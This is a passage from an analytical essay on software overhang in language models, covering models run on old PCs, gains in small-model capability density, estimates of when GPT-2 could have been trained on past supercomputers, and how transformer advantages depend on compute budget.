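| Pentium M, 1.7 GHz (2004) | 331.6 | 11.55 | 172–347 |
| Core i5, 1.7 GHz (2020) | 386.36 | 10.51 | 201–315 |
| Ryzen 5, 3.8 GHz (2024) | 927.27 | 15.95 | 479–482 |

On the 15-million-parameter model, the 2004 laptop was faster than the one from 2020, and the 2024 desktop was only 1.4 times faster than the 2004 laptop. The newest processor can perform several hundred billion operations per second, but Yeo's program runs on one core and doesn't use the instructions that process several numbers at once. The table therefore badly understates hardware progress. It also shows that a new machine gains little from a program that doesn't use its new features.

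The 486 had 32 MB of memory, too little for the 60 MB of weights in the 15-million-parameter model. *vellm*, another DOS program, stores each weight in one byte, so it needs only 24 MB for a model of that size. Its maker built it entirely with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Both projects used models trained only on simple children's stories, so the models are useful only for writing similar stories.

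The smallest machine is a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982 with a 1 MHz processor. AIToolly's *Soul Player C64* (2026) describes a transformer with about 25,000 parameters that fits on a floppy disk and takes about a minute per token. That is about 2,400 clock cycles per parameter, partly because the processor has no instruction for multiplication. The maker warns, in a description quoted in adunk's thread *Soul Player C64* (2026), that it "will produce broken sentences". One user in the thread typed "OH NO I'M ON FIRE" and got the reply "IGLAY!" A transformer can therefore run on such a machine, but this one's output has no practical use.

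The programmer Chris Wellons ran a language model with 360 million parameters under Windows XP on a laptop from about 2008 (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Everything I've learned so far about running local LLMs*). Wellons thought the technology would have been worth billions of dollars when the laptop was new.

The most useful output came from the setup on the point.free page, which runs Google's Gemma 4 26B on a server with a 2016 Xeon processor, 128 GB of old memory and no graphics card. The model has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only about 3.8 billion for each token, because it is divided into many sub-networks and only a few are used at a time. This design, called mixture of experts, needs enough memory for the whole model but only as much arithmetic as a much smaller one. A small helper model also predicts up to three tokens ahead, and the large model checks them together, which reduces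 how often the processor has to read from memory.

The ten-year-old server runs a current general-purpose model at a comfortable speed, which the page describes as "reading speed" without giving a number. People read about four words, or five tokens, per second. The weights take up about one byte each, so generating text at that speed without the helper would require reading about 19 GB per second, which is plausible for the server's memory.

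### Why these tests don't measure overhang

Almost none of the makers report a benchmark score. This would be easy to fix for the larger models, because a Pentium II running the same weights at the same precision would produce nearly the same tokens as a new server, only much more slowly. Anyone could use the published scores of Llama 3.2 1B as the scores for EXO's PC.

Old and new software are harder to compare for language models than for chess. In chess, hippke could measure an old program and a new one on the same scale, with the same time per move. No program from 1998 could attempt the open-ended questions that people ask language models, so the old software has no meaningful score. There is also no agreed time limit, so whether a Pentium II that takes eight hours to answer a question counts as capable of answering it depends on how long the user is willing to wait.

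The largest model that would fit in the machine's 128 MB of memory has about 100 million parameters, assuming one byte per weight and some space left for the operating system. At the speeds EXO measured, that model would take 6 to 10 seconds per token, or 30 to 45 minutes for 200 words. It could write grammatical English on many subjects, which no program could do in 1998, but its answers would often be wrong.

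### Better models for the same graphics card

A better way to measure software overhang in language models is to choose a machine and track the best model that fits on it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, came close to this in August 2025, when it compared the best models that fit on one high-end consumer graphics card with the best models of any kind. On average, the small models lagged by 6.3 months on a combined index of benchmarks and by about 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The lag was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, and the longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with this.

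A graphics card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. Epoch AI assumed that each parameter takes 0.54 bytes, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.6 GiB. The model's record of the conversation takes another 6.6 GiB and other software takes 2 GiB, for a total of 22.2 GiB, which just fits on a card sold as having 24 GB. Epoch AI raised its size limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters when a 32 GB card came out, so the lag it measured partly reflects better hardware.

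Epoch AI's table of models also shows how quickly the best scores rose among models of nearly the same size. Mistral 7B, released in October 2023, scored 18% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Llama 3 8B scored 30% in April 2024. In May 2025, a DeepSeek model with 8.2 billion parameters scored 61%, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of October 2024.

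Some of that gain came from using more compute to run the model. The DeepSeek model is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI notes that such models can average 20,000 tokens per response. A model that produces 127 tokens per second on an RTX 3090, a graphics card Nvidia launched in 2020, would generate that many in under three minutes. The 2016 server would take more than an hour at five tokens per second, and EXO's Pentium II would take 25 days with the billion-parameter model. Comparing a reasoning model with an older one of the same size is like comparing two chess programs while giving the newer one much more time per move.

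Longer reasoning is only part of the explanation, though. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found in April that small open models with reasoning switched off matched the scores frontier reasoning models had reached less than a year earlier, and that they scored even higher with reasoning switched on. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports that in the same tests Qwen 3.5, with 27 billion parameters, scored about as well as GPT-5, OpenAI's best model of August 2025.

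Epoch AI calculates that a model of that size just fits in the 24 GB of memory on an RTX 3090. A card from 2020 can therefore run a model that scores close to what the world's best model scored eight months earlier. However, the calculation allows for only about 8,000 tokens of text. At 20,000 tokens, the record of the conversation grows to about 15 GiB, and the model no longer fits unless it stores that record more compactly. Storing each weight in half a byte may also reduce accuracy somewhat.

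Small models have kept improving since then. Willison (2026) points out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the model, released in August, was one point behind two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The larger of those would need about 63 times as much memory as Qwen at the same precision. The difference in the compute needed to run them is probably much smaller, since most models that large are mixtures of experts. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* now ranks Qwen 3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B joint first among open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters.

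The speed of 127 tokens per second comes from InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*, which tested a model released on December 3, 2026. The same model ran at 34 tokens per second on an RTX 3060 with half the memory. The model includes an 11.5 GB lookup table that can stay in the computer's ordinary memory or on its disk instead of taking up memory on the card.

Users would probably notice a smaller improvement than the gain in benchmark scores. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) describes a small model that beats Qwen 3.8 27B on most published coding benchmarks. It ranked lower in the first independent test of real coding work because it read the code without editing any files. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern among open models of all sizes, which lag the best closed models by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by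 8 to 10 months on private ones. The improvement on fixed hardware is still large, because overstating progress by a few months can't account for the rise from guessing to 61%.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to turn such comparisons into a rate. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters.

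A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model, trained in a standard way on a trillion tokens, would need to match its benchmark scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Among 29 open models, the highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. The published version covers 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025, and Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives its doubling time as 3.5 months. At that rate, density would have grown about 170-fold over those 26 months.

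Christiano's factor of 50 in chess implies a doubling every three and a half years, twelve times slower than the doubling in density. But the two rates measure different things. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to more and better training data. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so a model of the same size took about eleven times as much computation to train. As in Jones's experiments with Hex, developers used more computation in training and so got better performance from the same computation at run time. A chess programmer who finds a better search method gains speed without that extra training.

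The rate also depends on a long extrapolation, because the reference models had at most 0.8 billion parameters and Xiao and colleagues used fitted curves to predict how larger ones would score. Their team also develops MiniCPM, one of the densest model families in the study. They acknowledge that some developers had tuned models to the benchmarks, which would inflate the density of newer models. I trust the direction of the trend much more than the figure of 3.5 months.

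Models' recall of obscure facts has not improved this way. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on obscure facts they can't work out by reasoning, such as the year an institution was founded. Across 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law predicts 1.29 points. Li's explanation is that a network can store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter, however well its developers train it.

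This limits how many facts a model on an old machine can store, however well it is trained. The 100 million parameters that suit EXO's Pentium II could hold 25 to 50 MB at most. Better training could improve how the model reasons and writes, but the model would have to look up most facts in files on the disk.

### What larger models contribute

Many of the best small models learned partly from larger ones. In this process, called distillation, developers have a large model produce answers or worked solutions, then train a small model to imitate them. The small model gets a full example of good reasoning for each problem, so it doesn't have to discover one by trial and error.

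In Epoch AI's table, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version trained further on solutions from its much larger R1 model, and this version scored 62%. It had the same number of parameters, so its weights needed no more memory. The comparison doesn't isolate R1's contribution, because the new version also learned to write long chains of reasoning and so used more compute per answer.

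Xiao and colleagues found that models made by distillation, or by pruning (removing the less useful parts of a network), usually had a lower density than the original models. For example, the small Llama 3.2 models were less dense than the 8-billion-parameter model they came from. Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers hadn't trained the compressed models for long enough. This finding is consistent with the result for Qwen, because a student with a billion parameters can get less out of each parameter than its teacher and still be the best model that fits on a small machine.

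The compute needed to run a distilled model doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher model. The version of Qwen trained on R1's solutions would have run on a large enough server in 2020, but nobody then had a model like R1 to produce those solutions.

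## How early could a modern language model have been trained?

By 2005, the fastest supercomputer could have trained GPT-2, the model that first brought OpenAI's language models wide attention in 2019. With the training methods of 2026, it could have matched GPT-2's benchmark scores in less than a week. The fastest computer of 1997 would have needed one to four years. These estimates count only arithmetic and assume that well-chosen text was available. Today's developers choose their text with the help of language models that didn't exist in 2005.

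### GPT-2 on old supercomputers

OpenAI never said how much computation it used to train GPT-2, so the blogger dynomight collected four estimates and settled on 10^21 FLOP. A standard formula, about six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, gives 1.9 × 10^20, but that counts only one pass through the text, and GPT-2 was trained on several. An unsourced claim that OpenAI used 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips for two days gives 8 × 10^20. The other two estimates are both 2.5 × 10^21, though one is for a model of the same size trained on 14 times as much text.

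From 2004 to 2008 the fastest computer in the world was BlueGene/L, which IBM built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. By November 2005 it ran at 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so training GPT-2 would have taken

10^21 / (2.8 × 10^14) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days.

The four estimates range from 8 to 103 days. According to TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), a ranking of supercomputers, 2.8 × 10^14 is the speed BlueGene/L reached on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations. Its theoretical peak was 3.67 × 10^14. The 41-day figure therefore assumes that training would run at 76% of the machine's peak speed for six weeks without a break, which is optimistic.

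Better methods have since reduced the computation needed to match GPT-2. In January 2026, nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's free program for training small language models, took 3.04 hours on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-center chips, to train a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks. The run used 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. That is 23 times less than dynomight's figure, though the reduction ranges from 4 to 58 times across the four estimates for GPT-2.

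At its Linpack speed, BlueGene/L would have finished nanochat's run in 1.8 days. A realistic estimate must allow for the time processors spend waiting for data. The H100s ran at about half their rated speed. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* assumes that Titan, the fastest supercomputer of late 2012, would have run at a quarter of its rated speed, and checked that figure by asking two AI models. Each range in the table runs from the time at full rated speed to the time at a quarter of it.

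| Supercomputer | Rated FLOP per second | GPT-2 with 10^21 FLOP | nanochat with 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red (1997) | 1.3 × 10^12 | 24–98 years | 1.1–4.2 years |
| BlueGene/L (2005) | 3.67 × 10^14 | 32–126 days | 1.4–5.5 days |
| Titan (2012) | 2.7 × 10^16 | 10–41 hours | 0.4–1.8 hours |

Even at a quarter of its speed, Titan would have finished before the eight H100s did. ASCI Red, which the US government bought for nuclear weapons research, could have completed the training only if the government had dedicated it to the task for years. Training the model on ASCI Red with OpenAI's original methods would not have been feasible.

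### Cheaper chips or better methods?

Karpathy's best-known figure is a 600-fold fall in the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level. In nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, he puts OpenAI's cost at $43,000 (32 chips × 168 hours × $8 per chip-hour) and his own at $73 (3.04 hours × $24 per hour). That is a fall of about 2.5-fold a year for seven years. He credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

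We can use the prices to make a rough estimate of how much of the fall in cost came from hardware. Google rated the TPU v3 at 123 trillion FLOP per second, and an H100 is eight times as fast, at 990 trillion. An hour on an H100 costs about $3, compared with $8 for the TPU v3. A dollar therefore pays for about 21 times as much computation as it did in 2019. The remaining factor of about 27 comes from algorithms, data and fuller use of the chips. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware accounts for slightly less than half of the fall in cost.

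This division doesn't depend on an estimate of GPT-2's training compute, so it is a useful check on the factor of 23. At full rated speed, 32 of Google's chips would perform 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in a week. If OpenAI got 42% of that speed, which is plausible, the total was 10^21 FLOP.

Only some of the improvements would help an old machine. FlashAttention 3, for example, arranges the arithmetic to suit recent Nvidia chips, so BlueGene/L would gain nothing from it. Other improvements reduce the amount of arithmetic. In three of every four layers, attention in nanochat's model covers only the last 1,024 tokens. The model also has about 150 million parameters that the program looks up in a table instead of multiplying, so they add almost no computation.

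The same distinction matters for the newer records. In February 2026 Karpathy cut the time to 2.91 hours by switching most of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers, and then to 2.76 by processing more text in each step. In March, switching to a new data set, Nvidia's ClimbMix, cut it to 2.02 hours. Six days later it fell to 1.80, thanks to changes that an AI agent had found on its own by experimenting on a model half as deep. The latest record seems to be 1.65 hours, from March 14, according to RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automatic summary of the project.

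The drop in training hours overstates how much these records would have helped ASCI Red, which had no fast 8-bit arithmetic. The 1.80-hour run trained a model of the same depth as the first, but on 8.7 tokens of text per parameter instead of 12. If each token took about as much computation as before, total computation fell by 28%, to 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP, while training time fell by 41%. At full speed, ASCI Red would then have needed about 280 days instead of 386.

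Scores also vary from run to run. When Karpathy trained the 2.02-hour version seven times, the results ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven fell short of GPT-2's 0.2565. The January run scored 0.2585, so its lead over GPT-2 was much smaller than the variation between runs. The 1.80-hour version beat GPT-2 more clearly, averaging 0.269 over five runs.

In a related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, the target is instead to match GPT-2's error in predicting text. Contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 39.9 seconds, all on eight H100s. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, then cut it to 6.7 seconds. His program uses the machine's ordinary processors to build tables of which tokens follow each short sequence in a collection of 37 billion tokens, and gives the most common ones to the model as hints. Counting word sequences is an old technique,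 and a supercomputer of 2005 could have done it. But the method saves computation by using more text, about four times as much as nanochat's whole January run. Part of the gain comes from passages that the tables contain almost word for word, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, so the gain may not carry over to benchmarks that test reasoning.

### A GPT-4-sized run in 2012

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Epoch AI estimated the largest model that anyone could have trained in 2012 with the GTX 580, a gaming card. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two of these cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom. Epoch AI ignored cost and set the limit at the point where moving data between cards would take up too much of the training time.

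Its simulator put the limit at 10^26 FLOP in three months, enough for a model as big as GPT-4. The run would have needed 1,024 groups of cards, each reading different parts of the text. Each group would have divided the model's layers into 32 stages, with 512 cards sharing the multiplications in each stage. The total is 1,024 × 32 × 512, or 16.8 million cards. At about $300 each, they would have cost $5 billion, compared with Epoch AI's figure of about $400 million for the chips that trained GPT-4.

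At full rated speed, 16.8 million cards would perform 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, twice what the run needs, which leaves some room for error. But several inputs are guesses, including the delay each time one card sends data to another. Splitting a single multiplication among 512 cards would be very sensitive to those delays. Developers today usually split one among only the eight chips in one machine, because the links between machines are much slower. The $5 billion also excludes electricity, the network and the computers to hold the cards. Nvidia rated the card at 244 watts, so the cards alone would draw about 4 gigawatts, as much as four large nuclear reactors produce. It is also unclear whether Nvidia could have made 16.8 million cards.

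MIT FutureTech estimated that the same 10^26 FLOP, its assumption for a model like Claude Opus, would cost $12 billion in 2026 dollars on Titan. This figure and Epoch AI's measure different things, although they are close. MIT FutureTech spread Titan's $97 million price over seven years of use and charged the training run only for its share, plus electricity. At a quarter of its rated speed, a single Titan would take about 470 years. Finishing in three months would take about 1,900 Titans, which would have cost about $180 billion to buy.

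Gaming cards come out so much cheaper because they offered about 19 times as much rated speed per dollar as Titan. Much of that advantage comes from lower precision. Titan is rated on 64-bit numbers, while the GTX 580 is rated on 32-bit numbers, which are accurate enough for training. The GTX 580 is eight times slower with 64-bit numbers.

MIT FutureTech estimates that the training would cost $105 million on today's hardware, based on about 70 million hours on an H100 at $1.50 an hour, with the chip running at 40% of its rated speed. The cost has therefore fallen 114-fold since 2012. On ENIAC, the US Army's 1946 computer, the same training would have cost $9 billion trillion. MIT FutureTech describes the fall from 1946 to 2012 as "719 trillion-fold", but its figures imply a 719 billion-fold fall.

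A smaller calculation may better show what was feasible in 2012. Sixty-four GTX 580s would have cost about $19,000. At 40% of their rated speed, they could have performed nanochat's 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP in about 12 days, provided a program could divide the model among them. Well-funded university groups could have bought that many cards. But they would have needed the methods of 2026 to train a model like GPT-2 on them, and dynomight thinks people in earlier decades had no way of knowing that such a model was worth the expense.

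### Training on much older machines

For machines older than ASCI Red, the evidence comes from much smaller networks. In *ATTN/11*, dbrll describes training a transformer on a real PDP-11/34A, a minicomputer from the 1970s. The single-layer model has 1,216 parameters, and its task is to reverse a sequence of eight digits. After 350 training steps, which took 5.5 minutes, it reversed all ten test sequences correctly. The program and model together use 19.2 KB of memory.

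The first version, written in the programming language Fortran, would have needed about 6.5 hours on the same machine. dbrll first gave each part of the network its own learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. dbrll then rewrote the program in the machine's assembly language, using whole-number arithmetic and a table in place of the exponential function. These changes cut the number of steps from 1,500 to 350 and the time per step from 15 seconds to about one, making training roughly 70 times faster. The speedup is an example of software overhang in training itself, on hardware about fifty years old. The final version's training time of 5.5 minutes doesn't include the experiments that led to it, some of which dbrll ran on a modern computer.

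Reversing digits is a good test of attention, the transformer's central mechanism, because the model has to learn which position to copy from regardless of which digit is there. Training a model to do this on a PDP-11 shows that attention doesn't need modern hardware, but it provides very little evidence about learning language. The program can generate as many practice sequences as needed, so it requires no collected data, and the rule is the same for every sequence. GPT-2 has more than a million times as many parameters as the PDP-11 model. If the PDP-11 handled one sequence per step, the whole training took roughly 20 million operations, and at that speed nanochat's run would take about 20 million years.

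Karpathy's earlier experiment used a task that people cared about in 1989, when Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network with 9,760 parameters to read handwritten digits from zip codes. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022, and his laptop trained it in about 90 seconds. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

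He then added modern methods one at a time, without enlarging the network.

| Change | Errors out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| Modern measure of error during training | 87 |
| Modern rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Random omission of some signals during training ("dropout"), with a simpler activation function | 32 |

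The errors fell by about 60%. The largest improvement came from shifting the images, a simple change that any programmer could have made in 1989. Because the last two changes required more passes through the images, training on the Sun would have taken up to 12 days instead of three. The finished network would have read digits as fast as before.

More data helped too. With 50,000 training images instead of 7,291, the old methods made 54 errors on the test digits and the new ones 24. Karpathy calls this an effective way to improve the 1989 system, since a larger data set doesn't slow the finished network. But his training run with the old methods, which made 100 passes through the larger set, would have taken the Sun three months, because it presented images about 30 times as often as the original training.

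After that he ran out of easy improvements. A small transformer with about the same number of parameters did worse than the old design, and he thought that several other modern techniques matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that a time traveler to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer. The Sun could have done substantially better with modern methods, but three decades of research reduced errors by 60% without producing a new kind of system.

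### Memory, networks and number formats

The old supercomputers had enough total memory to train GPT-2. Training usually requires four numbers per parameter: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes each, a model with 1.6 billion parameters needs about 26 GB, plus working space. ASCI Red had more than ten times that much, but it was spread across thousands of processors, so a programmer would have had to divide the model among them.

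The network is a bigger problem, and it is worse on the faster machine. nanochat's January run processed 524,288 tokens in each of its 16,704 steps, and after each step every part of the machine needs the updated weights. BlueGene/L had 131,072 processors, which leaves four tokens for each. That is too few to use the machine efficiently, so its programmers would also have had to split individual multiplications across processors, which would then have exchanged messages many times per step. At the Linpack speed, each step would last nine seconds. On ASCI Red at full speed, a step would last 33 minutes, which leaves plenty of time to exchange weights. Assuming a quarter of the rated speed may therefore be too pessimistic for ASCI Red and too optimistic for BlueGene/L.

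The H100's rating of 990 trillion FLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers, while supercomputer ratings are for 64-bit numbers. An old machine would do the same training at higher precision than the training needs, which wastes some of the hardware but doesn't harm the model. According to nanochat, going back from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers makes the model slightly stronger, so training could even stop a little earlier.

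### Where would the text have come from?

GPT-2's training text was 40 GB from more than 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. A reader of dynomight doubted that anyone could have assembled it in 2005. Reddit opened only in June of that year. nanochat's January run needed a similar amount of text, 8.8 billion tokens over 16,704 steps, or about 6.6 billion words.

Enough text was available by 2006, at least to a company that indexed the web. That year Google published counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of public web pages, 150 times what nanochat's run used. It is less clear whether enough was available in 1997, when far fewer people were writing online. MIT FutureTech argues that large collections of text depend on cheap computing, because people had to own computers before they could fill the web with writing, and digitizing printed books takes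 character-recognition software, which is itself a form of AI. Its cost estimates do not account for the text.

Quality is harder to supply than quantity. nanochat's January run used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages from the company Hugging Face. To build it, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 70B score several hundred thousand pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier on those scores and used it to pick pages from a much larger collection. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and read 15 trillion tokens, so by the formula of six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took

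6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about 145,000 times as much as nanochat's run, and BlueGene/L would have needed about 700 years to do it. ClimbMix also depends on later models, because Nvidia used a neural network to sort web text into groups and trained many small models to find the best mixture.

So the figure of 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP excludes a lot of computation used to choose the text. It is uncertain how much this matters. Switching from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix cut nanochat's training time by 27%, but Karpathy had tried several other data sets that gave worse results. The leaderboard has no run on text like GPT-2's, so nobody can tell how much of the factor of 23 comes from better text rather than better algorithms.

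People could have done some of the models' work. Reading half a million pages at one minute each would have taken four people about a year (8,000 hours), and their scores could have trained a simpler classifier. A laboratory in 2005 could also have skipped the classifier and used pages that the volunteer editors of web directories had already chosen, much as OpenAI relied on Reddit's voters. Even if that text had been no better than GPT-2's training text and the new algorithms had saved no computation, BlueGene/L would have finished training in one to four months. ASCI Red would have needed at least 24 years, so the case for 1997 depends on how much of nanochat's saving would remain without later models.

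## Do better algorithms depend on bigger computers?

The estimates for ASCI Red and BlueGene/L use the actual size of nanochat's training run. A bolder calculation takes the factor by which modern methods save computation in today's largest runs and applies it to machines that could manage only much smaller ones. For the transformer, this can exaggerate the gain several hundredfold. The transformer may have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of thousands with 2023 computing budgets, but the factor would probably have been under ten on a home PC from 2001. Whether anyone could have found such methods on old machines is harder to settle, though chess provides a figure for how much computation it can take to find them.

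### The transformer on small budgets

Before the transformer appeared in 2017, many language models used a network called an LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer compares each token directly with earlier ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the same collection of web pages. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned each kind separately.

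They compared the networks by loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token, after subtracting the roughly 1.9 points that no model can eliminate because text is never fully predictable. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. They extrapolate a factor of about 77 at the amount of computation typically used for a notable model in 2017.

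The factor grows because the two networks follow different curves. If C is the training computation in FLOP, the fitted curves are

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067).

The transformer's curve starts higher but falls faster. Setting the two losses equal shows how many times more computation an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with C:

C^0.388 / 106,000.

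These published numbers are rounded, so the formula gives 6.8 and 25 where the experiments gave 7.9 and 29. That is close enough to estimate roughly what a month of training would have shown on older machines. The lower figures for the supercomputers assume a quarter of the rated speed.

| Machine | FLOP in 30 days | Extra computation an LSTM would need |
|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz | 3 × 10^12 | none (0.6 times as much) |
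| Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) | 0.6–1.2 × 10^14 | 2–3 times |
| Pentium 4, 1.5 GHz (2001) | 1.3–2.5 × 10^15 | 7–9 times |
| ASCI Red (1997) | 0.8–3.4 × 10^18 | 85–145 times |
| BlueGene/L (2005) | 2.4–9.5 × 10^20 | 760–1,300 times |
| Notable model of 2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 3,600 times |

Applying the algorithmic gain measured at 2023 scale to a Pentium 4 would overstate the Pentium 4's gain by a factor of about 450. In Christiano's terms, most of the transformer's advantage at large compute budgets is adaptation to bigger computers.

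The estimates in the middle of the table are much more reliable than those at the ends. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves to training runs of 10^16 FLOP and above, and their largest transformer probably used about 2 × 10^17. The Pentium 4 is just below that range and ASCI Red is somewhat above it, but the bottom row requires extending the curves by five orders of magnitude. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, their estimate of total progress by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The crossing point near 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would do better, is also extrapolated.

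Gundlach and colleagues' central estimate of total progress is 3,360-fold. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They suggest that better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, many small improvements or an error in their own exponents could explain the difference. With 10^16 FLOP of compute, they think the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

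One other large gain in their account depends on scale, and it comes from changing how developers divide a computing budget between model size and the amount of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any additional computation into a larger model. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that developers should increase the model and the amount of text in equal proportion, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling after the team's model. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the newer rule reduces the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget and 1.8 at the budget of a month on BlueGene/L at full speed. For a month on ASCI Red it saves almost nothing, because the two rules agree at about that size. On much smaller budgets the newer rule helps again, because the older one makes the model too small instead of too large.

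Some improvements seem to help equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer without several refinements made after 2017, and its loss fell with scale at almost the same rate as the modern version's (an exponent of 0.089 against 0.093). Most of the individual refinements saved less than a factor of two in compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts a factor of 21.7, but the changes together gave 7.9. In Wu's experiments with KataGo, the product of the separate gains was lower than the combined gain, so multiplying gains measured separately can either overestimate or underestimate their combined effect.

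The LSTM is the weakest part of the comparison. Researchers have spent years learning how to enlarge transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on doing the same for LSTMs. They admit that better settings might narrow the gap, and they cite a precedent. Many people believed that an older training rule, SGD, was inherently worse for transformers than its successor, Adam, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap between the two.

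### Which other advances depend on scale?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues call an advance "compute-dependent" if it helps little or does harm on a small compute budget but helps a lot on a large one, and "compute-independent" if it helps about equally on both. To test the distinction, they trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, changing one component at a time. The table gives each change's compute-equivalent gain, where a value below 1 means the change wasted computation.

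| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (shares stored data to save memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks at only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization (keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding (tells the network how far apart tokens are) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
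| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two changes hurt the small model and had roughly no effect on the larger one, which is the pattern expected of a compute-dependent advance. Sparse attention probably did better than the table suggests. With it, the larger model reached a loss of 3.418, clearly below the unmodified model's 3.542. Sanderson and colleagues define the gain by how soon a modified model reaches the unmodified model's final loss, so a model that ends with a lower loss should score above 1. The same problem affects multi-query attention, but by a much smaller margin.

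The supposedly compute-independent changes helped at both model sizes, but their combined gain fell by nearly half as the model grew. If the same trend held for even smaller models, old machines would have gained more from these changes than modern ones do. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped every run after 50,000 steps, while a full run of this kind takes about 600,000.

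Sanderson and colleagues relied on published results for the largest advances. The lower end of their estimate for the transformer, a gain of 20 to 50 times, comes from a translation task on which the original transformer matched or beat earlier systems with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10^19. They credit layer normalization and rotary position encoding with gains of about 1.7 times each. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson, one of the team, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer, sparse attention and mixture of experts account for 86 to 89% of the total by the team's estimates. That is close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, although the two lists share only the transformer.

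An advance that works at any scale may still need a particular kind of machine. FlashAttention, for example, cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the small model and from 484 to 320 for the larger one, without changing the amount of computation. Sanderson and colleagues classify it as compute-independent because it helps at every size, but it works by exploiting the difference between the fast and slow memory in a graphics processor.

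### Did the ideas have to wait for the hardware?

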